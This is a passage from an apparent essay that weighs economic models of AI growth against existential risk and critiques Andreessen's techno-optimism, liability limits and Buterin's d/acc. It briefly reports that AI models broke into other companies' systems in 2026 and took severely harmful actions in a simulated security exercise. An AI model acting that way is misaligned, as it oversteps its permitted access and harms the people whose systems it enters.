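- If *γ* is 1 or less, people never become willing to give up enough consumption, and a catastrophe is certain at any speed. If *γ* is below 1, faster growth can also bring the catastrophe forward.
- Safety may improve with the calendar and not with technology. In one of their examples, faster growth brings dangerous inventions forward while protective measures arrive no sooner, and this takes the chance of long-term survival from some positive number to zero.
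- The danger may come from developing new technology and not from having it. Suppose that yearly risk rises with the speed of development to the power *ζ*. Without any safety policy, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^*ζ* and halves the number of years, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(*ζ*−1). At *ζ* = 1 speed makes no difference, because society draws the same balls from Bostrom's urn but sooner. At *ζ* = 2 the total risk doubles.
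- Policy may be bad enough, for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth.

The third case seems the most relevant to AI. If companies release AI models faster than anyone can test them, releasing two in a year is probably more than twice as dangerous as releasing one. A good safety policy makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model more favourable to speed here too, but they say the effect is still ambiguous.

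Their argument is also about speeding up all technology together, so it does not cover a surge in AI alone. They accept that speeding up vaccine development while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than a general change of speed would.

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) drew a simpler lesson for executives: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the newsletter also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner saying that faster growth raises the risk from new experiments if the danger increases more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation.

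The model does not support accelerationist arguments against regulation, because in the model growth lowers risk largely by making people willing to accept strict rules sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if Andreessen means society should never give up much consumption for safety, "it is not for reasons presented in this paper".

There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But people already know that they may fall ill, whereas they may not recognise a danger that has never occurred. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that risk starts to fall only if people notice the danger and can coordinate. If an AI's values become fixed before people realise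 that growth is making extinction more likely, the protective measures may never come.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept if AI also brought fast growth. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% a year but has a *δ* = 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years *T* to run it, and consumption stays constant after they stop.

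By Jones's reasoning, people should keep running the AI as long as *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, is below *g*/*δ*, which is 10. Once *v* reaches that level, a year of life is too valuable to gamble with, and they should stop. In the United States, *v* is about 6, because official safety policy implies a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

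How long that takes depends on *γ*. Let *c* be consumption, with today's level as 1:

- If *γ* = 1, *v* = 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. By then the chance of extinction has reached 33%.
- If *γ* = 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%, after about four and a half years. The chance of extinction is then 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so people should not turn the AI on at all. Jones says he made up both risks to show how sensitive the answer is.

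In a second model everyone faces the danger once, at the start. The table shows the largest risk that people should accept:

| What AI brings | *γ* just above 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year and not 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because utility has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives can justify more risk because their value isn't limited in this way. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a second century of life is worth about as much as the first.

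Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate and gives AI no effect on death rates, the acceptable risk with *γ* = 2 and unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because longer lives are worth more when the future counts for more. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster for ever, but he doesn't think the result depends on this. In a simpler example where the same number of people are born each year, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

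These numbers are a poor guide to policy. People in the model can only take the risk or refuse it, and Jones notes that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added economic growth without AI and pauses for safety work to the model. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and the new results include cases where a pause is best.

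### How much should people spend on safety?

Jones returned to one of the missing options, spending to reduce the risk, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), which assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head.

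In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending on safety could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That figure is based only on people now alive, and it rises to 29.5% if people also value one future generation of the same size.

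He then ran ten million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. On average the best amount was 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of them it was zero. His approximate rule is that spending is worthwhile if

*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove, *T* is the number of years available and *W* is what people would pay to remove all of that risk, in years of output. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the danger were only 0.1%, the result would be 0.3 and people should spend nothing. An optimist can therefore consistently oppose the spending, but only by arguing that the risk is tiny or that nobody knows how to reduce it.

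Jones adds that AI companies' decisions have huge effects on other people, so markets alone will almost certainly not produce the right amount of safety. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for the research.

### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised many readers because he had done more than almost anyone to draw attention to existential risk. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for ageing, a condition that everyone has and that will otherwise be fatal.

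He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, they would have 1,400, unless it kills them all, which happens with probability *p*. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

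The 97% applies only to a choice between now and never. When people can wait for safety research, Bostrom finds that the best delay depends on how large the risk is at the start and how fast research reduces it:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| A tenth | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
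| Half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Nine-tenths | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Delay is useless if safety doesn't improve, and needn't last long if it improves very fast. The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate. Discounting the future by 3% a year makes people more cautious, because the centuries they might gain count for less. At that discount rate, they should never launch if the risk starts at 50% and never falls.

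Bostrom's model makes short delays look much more harmful than they are because it simplifies the death rate. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.76% of people die in a year, because most people are not old. In his model, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as the yearly fall in the risk from AI is greater than the death rate multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months at his death rate and about ten years at the real one, even after allowing for the ageing of the people now alive.

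Bostrom's more detailed models divide the time into the years before an AI is ready to launch and a possible pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. In many cases the best plan is therefore to build quickly and then pause for a few months or years. In one version, researchers test the system repeatedly during the pause, and launch early if it passes or wait if it keeps failing. He notes that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A pause is also harder to maintain when rivals are close behind, and he warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good.

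The answer depends on a person's age and health. A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years with little danger, but someone who is very old or sick probably can't, and so has reason to prefer an earlier launch.

Bostrom counts only people now alive and says that other considerations would matter to an overall judgement. Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient, because policymakers may use the conclusion and ignore the limits. He thinks most people would be appalled by a 20% chance of extinction in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom's calculation shows what would maximise years of life, but people want other things too, and many care about their grandchildren, including those not yet born.

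### Where the safety comes from

The models disagree largely because each assumes a different source of safety.

| Model | Source of safety | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | A richer society buys it through good policy | Faster growth usually lowers the total risk |
| Jones, on growth | None | The acceptable risk ranges from about 2% to over 90% |
| Jones, on spending | Money, which Jones assumes can reduce the risk | Spend about 8% of output a year on average |
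| Bostrom | Delay, during which research makes progress | Wait between no time and a few years in most cases |

They assign a number to how well the safety measures work, but none of them specifies what the measures are or who must carry them out.

Accelerationists can use these models to show that delay does harm and that permanent stagnation would be dangerous. But the argument that growth leads to safety fails if nobody spends the added wealth on safety. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or about one dollar in every 850,000 of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is probably far too low, partly because it leaves out what safety rules cost the economy. Even if the true figure were 1,000 times larger, it would be only about 0.1% of output, compared with the 8% that Jones recommends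 for the United States. Someone who says that wealth will make AI safe but opposes the spending and the rules is rejecting the step that the argument depends on.

Advocates of delay have to explain what will happen during the delay. In Bostrom's model, a ban that leads to no safety research gains nothing unless the AI is so dangerous that people should never build it. Meanwhile, people keep dying and the other man-made dangers remain. Advocates have a much stronger case for a delay that includes a research programme, tests that decide when it ends and an exemption for medical AI.

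It would be most useful to know how much a year of safety work reduces the risk from AI. Nobody can measure this for extinction, but researchers can for lesser harms. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, for example, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5 did. If harmful actions kept falling at that rate as models became more capable, then by Bostrom's table, a short delay would be better than a long one. If they stopped falling, the level of remaining risk would matter a great deal.

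## The charge that optimism without safeguards is a rationalisation

Many of Andreessen's critics take little interest in growth rates or break-even points. They suspect that his optimism is a rationalisation, a justification for a view that he really holds for another reason, such as profit. They often mix up three different charges:

- **Omission:** the optimist names no safeguard against the dangers.
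- **Interest:** the author makes money if people accept the conclusion.
- **Ideology:** the doctrine protects an industry, whatever its authors believe.

The charges of omission, self-interest and ideology each need different evidence. Anyone can check for an omission by reading the text, and for a financial interest by looking up the author's investments. The charge of ideology is harder to prove because it concerns the effects of many people holding a belief. One charge can also be true of a person when the others are not, since a philosopher with no investments may forget about safeguards and an investor may describe them in detail.

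### The charge of omission

Alan Jacobs made this charge when he asked who would carry out the plan for defence in Andreessen's June 2023 essay. Jacobs pointed out that cyberdefence and biological defence are normally the work of national governments, whereas Andreessen resists nearly every government attempt to regulate AI. The essay assigns the work to governments and companies in general, but to no particular agency or firm. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so his complaint does not come from pessimism.

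Marcus listed the manifesto's omissions, including the Chernobyl accident, thalidomide and the threat of nuclear war. He added that it ignores the success of airworthiness rules in keeping flying so safe. Andreessen says he believes in testing ideas empirically, but Marcus found that he cites no empirical study. The conservative publication The American Mind similarly objected that Andreessen never defines technology and neglects its darker products, such as nuclear missiles.

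Héctor Pérez-Urbina makes the most careful academic version of this charge in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025). He chose 14 texts, two each by seven executives and investors with power over how companies fund and build AI, and labelled the sentences with a fixed set of codes. Some codes marked excessive trust in technology, such as the belief that it is always the answer. Others marked how the writer responded to worries about AI. He scored each text by subtracting its total against the doctrine from its total for it, counting the more forceful statements double and adjusting for length.

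Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledged some risk, but in each of them the writer then excused it, played it down or offered more technology as the cure. Only Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no concerns.

That result supports the charge of omission. The scores are less useful for judging safeguards, because a technical solution to a worry counts double in favour of the doctrine. An engineer who proposed a safety valve to keep an air tank from bursting would raise his score. Refuting a false alarm would also raise it, even if his evidence was good.

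Optimists can reply that a manifesto should rouse people and need not also set out safeguards. They can also cite Deutsch's point that no precaution works against an unforeseen danger, but that doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered viruses, which people foresaw long ago.

### The charge of interest

Jacobs thought it ironic that Andreessen accuses academics of taking money to attack AI, when "the more AI succeeds the more he gets paid". Seyram Avle and Jean Hardy, who study technology and society, wrote in The Conversation in April 2024 that faith in a technological fix for every problem is "rather convenient" for very rich people who can profit from the industry. An earlier article there argued that ending concern for ethics and the environment would leave people like Andreessen free to profit from their inventions, including some that taxpayers had funded.

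*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) links the manifesto to the speculative nature of venture capital. A venture fund buys shares in companies that may be worth little now but would be worth a lot if a predicted future arrives, so it gains when others come to believe the prediction.

David Karpf's *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* (2023) examines particular investments by Andreessen's firm. The firm had backed Civitai, an online marketplace for AI models. According to a 404 Media investigation, Civitai let users offer each other rewards for making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The firm was also one of the largest investors in Axie Infinity, an online game that promised players an income in cryptocurrency. Karpf calls the game a Ponzi scheme that seriously harmed thousands of people in the Philippines. He thinks legislators began to scrutinise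 the firm's companies because they had been paying attention, not because they had become pessimists.

Andreessen also had a direct interest in one part of his 2023 plan, the call for no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He sat on the board of Meta, which released its Llama 2 model for download the month after his essay appeared.

Optimists reply that critics have reversed cause and effect. People who believe in a technology naturally invest in it, and Andreessen was enthusiastic about software long before the AI boom. He was open about the connection, ending his essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" the engineers who build AI. His financial interests were also mixed. His firm owned shares in OpenAI, which would have gained from rules that kept out smaller rivals, yet he attacked such rules.

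Optimists can also cite Pérez-Urbina's results in reply. All seven writers stood to profit from AI, yet their texts ranged from Andreessen's, which were extremely one-sided in favour of technology, to Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, which scored heavily the other way. So a financial interest in AI does not determine what a person says about it. A critic could answer that Amodei profits from looking responsible, and Pérez-Urbina suspects that cautious optimism may be a "strategic shield" for the industry. But if enthusiasm and caution both count as signs of self-interest, nothing an executive writes could be evidence against the charge.

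### How much an interest should count

A financial interest in a conclusion does not make the argument for it wrong. A geometry proof is just as good if somebody paid for it, because readers can check each step. What AI models did in 2026 is evidence against Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals, whether or not he profits from making it.

Interests matter when readers have to take somebody's word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think an AI system is as likely to be safe as not. An independent tester calls 90% of safe systems safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. If she calls this one safe, the odds change by the ratio of those two figures:

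odds after = odds before × P(says "safe" if it is safe) / P(says "safe" if it is not)

The ratio is 4.5, so your confidence that the system is safe should rise from 50% to about 82%. If an investor would call 99% of safe systems safe and 90% of unsafe ones, the ratio is 1.1, and his assurance should raise your confidence from 50% to only about 52%. If he said the system was dangerous, your confidence should fall to about 9%, because he says that about 1% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones.

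Arguments that people make against their own interest deserve extra weight. Marcus had founded two AI companies when he criticised the manifesto. Avle and Hardy criticise Bill Gates in The Conversation, and a note under their article discloses that his foundation gives money to the publication.

Financial interests often bias claims through selection rather than false statements. The Consilience Project, an online publication about risks to society, cites an analysis in which privately funded research was four times as likely as publicly funded research to reach a favourable conclusion about a drug. In 2003 Joel Lexchin and colleagues reviewed many such comparisons and found that the methods of industry-funded studies were no worse than those of other studies. They thought the bias might come from testing drugs against poorly chosen alternatives and leaving disappointing results unpublished.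 Readers of an optimist who profits from AI should likewise pay most attention to what he has left out.

### The charge of ideology

Bhalla and Robinson are less concerned with Andreessen's wealth than with what his kind of optimism excuses. They trace the idea to the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who argued that God had made the best of all possible worlds. Voltaire mocked this in *Candide* because it let comfortable people ignore suffering. Bhalla and Robinson think faith in markets now has the same effect, because if growth and technology will solve everything, nobody has to decide who should benefit and who should bear the harm.

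Bhalla and Robinson's best example for catastrophic risk is COVID-19. Scientists invented vaccines quickly, but many people couldn't get them because rich countries hoarded doses and refused to waive patents. Bhalla and Robinson link this to more than a million avoidable deaths.

The Consilience Project uses "technocapitalism" to mean the belief that technology drives history and that privately funded startups must supply it. It repeats Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's criticism from the 1990s that Silicon Valley's talk of liberation strengthened people who were already privileged. In *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, Slaughter (2024) writes that shallow idealism and naivety "mask the underlying self-interest" of the industry and its investors.

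Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, suggest how this could happen without anyone planning it. They found that the manifesto treats market success as moral legitimacy and presents caution as ideological or irrational. If profit shows that a company is doing good, then a regulator who restrains a profitable company must be doing harm.

A doctrine can suit an industry and still be true, as the germ theory of disease did for soap makers. Faith in technology also extends well beyond Silicon Valley. Ashcroft, in *Techno-optimists will doom us all*, notes that the British government's strategy for reaching net zero carbon emissions depends on a range of technologies working. She thinks such promises appeal because they avoid the social, political and economic costs of other solutions, a motive unrelated to venture capital.

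Critics of AI have doctrines too. Oldenburg and Papyshev used the same questions to analyse a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will cause human extinction, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does now. They concluded that all three outlooks narrow the choices governments consider. Fear of extinction, for example, steers governments towards centralised control.

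To prove the charge of ideology, a critic would need to show that officials who accepted the doctrine dropped safeguards they would otherwise have kept. Pérez-Urbina says he did not study such effects, and the other critics mostly infer them from the doctrine's wording.

### Telling rationalisation from sincere belief

People who rationalise usually believe what they are saying, so sincerity is weak evidence against the charge. Andreessen writes that a polygraph test of the sincere AI safety campaigners would show that "they really mean it", and the same test would probably show that he does too. Better signs of rationalisation are double standards of proof, indifference to new evidence, and conduct that departs from stated principle.

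Andreessen applies a double standard of proof. He asks people who fear AI what would falsify their view, but names no result that would refute his own claim that technology can solve every material problem. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into separate premises, traces his dispute with Yudkowsky partly to this question of testability. It finds that Yudkowsky does describe a specific, testable scenario.

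He also relies on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about technology. Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever predicted harm correctly and, if so, where those people were in the archive. Alice Hamilton was right about leaded petrol, and Molina and Rowland were right about CFCs. We have to count both true and false alarms to judge how seriously to take a new one.

Jacobs noticed another inconsistency. Early in the essay, every child's future AI tutor is described as "infinitely compassionate", but in the discussion of danger, AI is described as only mathematics and code that wants nothing. Software that can act compassionately without feeling anything can also act destructively without wanting to.

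Bhalla and Robinson complain that he asserts things without evidence, but they do the same when they declare that optimism of any kind is "always a dangerous philosophy".

It is less clear how Andreessen responds to new evidence. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him in May 2026 calling AI "a form of alchemy that turns sand into thought", much the same image as in the manifesto. But he said this two months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, so the quote cannot show how he responded to that news. Someone who sincerely held in 2023 that AI has no goals should now either explain why the break-ins don't count against that claim or revise it.

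A change of mind can also look suspicious. Five of the seven people Pérez-Urbina studied became more favourable to the doctrine over time, while investment in AI was growing rapidly. Sundar Pichai of Google wrote in 2020 about why AI needed regulation, and in 2025 about a golden age of innovation. Better technology or fiercer competition may have persuaded him, but two texts per person are too few to tell.

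We learn most about how firmly people hold a principle when it conflicts with their interests. In his 2020 essay "It's Time to Build", Andreessen complained that America's most desirable cities had far too little housing. The Atlantic reported that in 2022 he and his wife objected to a plan to allow multifamily housing in Atherton, the rich California town where they lived, partly because it would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values". He can evidently set a principle aside when it threatens his property. This doesn't prove that his views on AI are insincere, since many people support new housing in general but oppose it near their own homes.

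Karpf sees a similar inconsistency in the firm's politics. The manifesto lists regulatory capture as an enemy. Two months later, however, Horowitz announced that the firm would fund candidates who shared its vision of technology, and he asked for "clear regulation" to remove bad actors from cryptocurrency. This is weaker evidence, because asking for rules against fraud is not in itself regulatory capture.

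Critics of the oil company Exxon have a much stronger case than critics of Andreessen. Exxon's scientists produced some of the earliest climate models, and Slaughter recalls that these showed how disruptive burning fossil fuels would be. The company later spent years publicly casting doubt on the same science. None of Andreessen's critics discussed here cites a private document in which he admits a danger that he denies in public. They have shown that he is careless with evidence in ways that suit his business, but either rationalisation or ordinary overconfidence could explain this.

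### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen responds to the charge of self-interest by making the same charge against the other side. He uses a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which Yandle based on his experience reviewing regulations for the US government. Yandle had expected companies to oppose costly rules, but found that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

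Yandle illustrated this with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws close their legal competitors for a day. Politicians can therefore do the bootleggers a favour while appearing to side with the Baptists. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle noted that scholars had since applied the theory to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

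Andreessen moves the story to Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. His Baptists are people who honestly fear AI, and his bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who would make more money if safety rules kept out startups and open-source rivals. He thinks people paid by universities, think tanks or campaign groups to attack AI are probably bootleggers too. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gives as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI as well as some concerns.

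Andreessen says that the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger. This example is weaker than it looks, because the assets of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, grew more slowly than the American economy from 2008 to 2022 (by about two-thirds, compared with about three-quarters, neither adjusted for inflation). The big banks also fought much of the act, and regulators now make them hold more capital against losses.

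His suspicion of large AI companies is still reasonable. A safety rule that costs every developer $10 million would be trivial for OpenAI but would bankrupt a startup with $5 million in the bank. Lawmakers can reduce large companies' advantage by exempting small developers.

But Yandle's theory explains how rules win political support, not whether they are good. DuPont was in a bootlegger's position when it began supporting limits on CFCs, because it expected to sell the substitutes, yet the Montreal Protocol that followed is saving the ozone layer. Yandle's list of badly designed regulations includes the catalytic converter requirement, because some drivers ruined the device by filling up with cheaper leaded petrol. That was a real fault, but the rule also helped cause the huge fall in Americans' blood lead levels.

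Yandle's theory also applies to investors. He wrote that regulatory reform is "a burden for some and a relief for others", and *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) extends his account to deregulation and calls the phenomenon universal. In the campaign against AI rules, the Baptists are people who sincerely think that faster AI will save lives, and the bootleggers are investors whose companies would have to pay for safety measures. Andreessen says that some safety advocates are both, and the same could be true of him.

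A rule can shield a company from competition, whereas having no rule leaves rivals free to compete, as an optimist might point out. But companies can also make a lot of money from the absence of a rule. Before there were limits on lead, refiners sold leaded petrol without paying for the damage to children.

### Who keeps the gains from innovation

Optimists also reply that investors' profits hardly matter, because nearly all the benefit of innovation goes to other people. Andreessen puts innovators' share at about 2%, a figure from a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus.

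Nordhaus used data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the gain from new technology goes to innovators as profit above the normal return on investment. If innovators kept most of the gain, profits should have risen strongly when productivity did, but if competition passed it on to customers, prices should have been lower than they would otherwise have been. He found that most of the gain went to customers.

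NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that he arrived at 2.2% in two steps. Innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and their share then shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy them. Nordhaus put the rate of shrinkage at about 20% a year. A simplified version of the calculation gives the innovator's share of all present and future gains as

share = *a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*)

where *a* is the share at the start, *d* is the yearly rate at which it shrinks and *r* is the rate at which we discount future gains. With *a* at 7% and *d* at 20%, a discount rate of about 9% gives his 2.2%.

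The finding gives optimists a good argument against needless rules. If such a rule stops a useful invention, the innovator loses about $2 of every $100 in lost benefits and the public loses the rest. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek, makes this point in its title. But the finding does not rebut the charge of self-interest, because 2.2% of a very large sum is still a lot of money. If AI added $5 trillion a year to the world's output, that share would be $110 billion a year.

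Nordhaus himself used the figure to question investors' enthusiasm. The stock market value of "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion from 1995 to 2000. He showed that this could make sense if the companies would keep 90% of the gains from their innovations, but past experience suggested they would keep about 2%. Technology shares collapsed from March 2000. Cafe Hayek reports that Nordhaus also suggested excess optimism as one reason why innovators work for so little. If Nordhaus was right, Andreessen is probably sincere, but his forecasts deserve less trust.

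The 2.2% figure is based on gains over half a century in which no new technology caused a global catastrophe, so it cannot be used to work out who bears the losses from rare disasters. It also leaves out harms that never appear in business accounts, such as lead in children's blood. In addition, a company's share of the gains has no fixed relation to its share of the losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's new technology has a 99% chance of bringing $100 billion in benefits, of which the company keeps $2.2 billion, and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $20 trillion. The company can lose at most $50 billion, the value of its assets.

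| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $2.2 billion | $0.5 billion | About $1.7 billion better off |
| Everyone, including the company | $99 billion | $200 billion | $101 billion worse off |

The company would go ahead even though it keeps only a tiny share of the benefits, because it would bear an even smaller share of the disaster.

### Where markets, liability and reputation fall short

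Some optimists answer the charge that they omit safeguards by saying that markets, courts and reputation already supply them, because a company that hurts people loses customers and pays damages. Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture capital firm General Catalyst, and his co-author Kevin Maney wrote in 2022 that investing for profit and investing for good are now the same thing. They predict, in a passage that Pérez-Urbina quotes, that companies whose technology does good and avoids harmful consequences "will win in the years to come".

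This works fairly well when the victims are customers, the cause is clear and the company survives to pay. The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, which gives every aircraft maker a strong reason to be careful, but the penalty came only after hundreds of people had died.

Reputation protects outsiders much less than it protects customers. Civitai users who ordered sexual deepfakes may have been satisfied with them, but the people in the pictures were not customers. The Consilience Project cites the economist Joseph Stiglitz's argument that markets need some regulation because side effects such as pollution would otherwise overwhelm them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes accelerationists' "blind faith in markets" as even more worrying than their faith in technology. Lawsuits can protect outsiders only if they can prove who harmed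 them, which the victims of leaded petrol could not do.

Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. A court cannot collect more than the defendant has, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The company in the example would pay about $500 million at most to remove the 1% risk of disaster, because it has only $50 billion to lose. For society, removing the risk would be worth up to $200 billion, or 400 times as much. Fortune noted that Andreessen's manifesto attacks experts who play God "with total insulation from the consequences", but limited liability also gives investors a good deal of insulation by protecting their wealth outside the company.

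Nuclear power, which Andreessen wants much more of, is an example of the problem. In 1957 a US government study estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public money and capped total liability at $560 million, 8% of the study's worst case. Japanese law set no cap on the liability of the Fukushima plant's owner, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance for the site. The accident cost more than ¥20 trillion, and the government had to take over the company to keep it operating.

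Governments could make AI companies buy more insurance, and an insurer with its own money at stake would want to inspect their safety measures. But insurers base their prices largely on past losses, and nobody has records of losses from an AI that escaped control. Insurers also could not pay for the worst cases, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than about $1 trillion of capital between them.

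The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. The company would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or kill the people it would owe. The break-ins of 2026 might be suitable cases. However, courts would have to make a difficult estimate of the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and they normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. An optimist who relies on liability to prevent catastrophes would therefore probably have to support a change in the law.

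## Optimists who name safeguards, from 2023 to 2026

Six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto came out, Vitalik Buterin answered it with a 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023). In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with Andreessen that technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade of delay would be very harmful. But he thought the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that companies will not find the right direction just by maximising profit. He credited the ozone layer's recovery to governments agreeing to save it, not to Andreessen's "techno-capital machine".

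### Why Buterin treats AI as an exception

Many optimists compare AI to the printing press and the aeroplane, and note that pessimists were wrong about those. Buterin agrees that they were wrong, but he thinks AI is different because it is a new type of mind that may overtake ours. The closest precedents he can find are events such as humans surpassing monkeys. If he is right, the many past false alarms about machines are weak evidence about AI.

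Buterin has three main fears. One is extinction. He argues that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave some people alive to rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might hunt down the survivors. Another is that people will survive but no longer matter. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which machines run everything and humans live comfortably but, in his view, as pets.

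The third fear is a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Dictators have always needed many people to watch the population and fight their wars, and some of those people refuse. Buterin observed that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that a political elite of the same size could use similar technology to control a country. An army of perfectly obedient robots would be enough, so the danger would remain even if AI is only a tool with no goals of its own, as Andreessen argues.

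### Defence and decentralisation

Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He judges a technology by whether it makes attack easier or defence easier, and whether it works without giving more power to a central authority.

Buterin thinks defence and decentralisation are connected. Switzerland has been able to leave most decisions to its cantons and to referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. When attack is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may then stay in charge for good. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) explained what goes wrong when people drop one part of the idea. Decentralised acceleration without defence leaves everyone exposed to whoever attacks first. Defence without decentralisation leads towards Bostrom's freedom tags, and the centre may itself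 be the source of the danger. Defence without acceleration fails in the long run, because somebody will cheat and get ahead.

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four areas: physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. In the information area, people may disagree about who the attacker is. His best biological example is clean indoor air. He wants filters, ventilation, cheap air tests and far-ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in occupied rooms, so that clean air protects people from airborne disease the way clean water protects them from cholera.

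None of these measures has to work perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person with a new virus infects three others, and that cleaner air halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people also put on a mask when an air tester detects the virus, and this prevents 60% of the infections they would have been involved in, the figure falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.96. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 5.9 million new cases without these measures and 66 with them. Filters can be installed before anyone has identified the virus, so clean air is a good answer to Deutsch's point about unforeseen dangers. It would not stop a disease that spreads by touch or through food.

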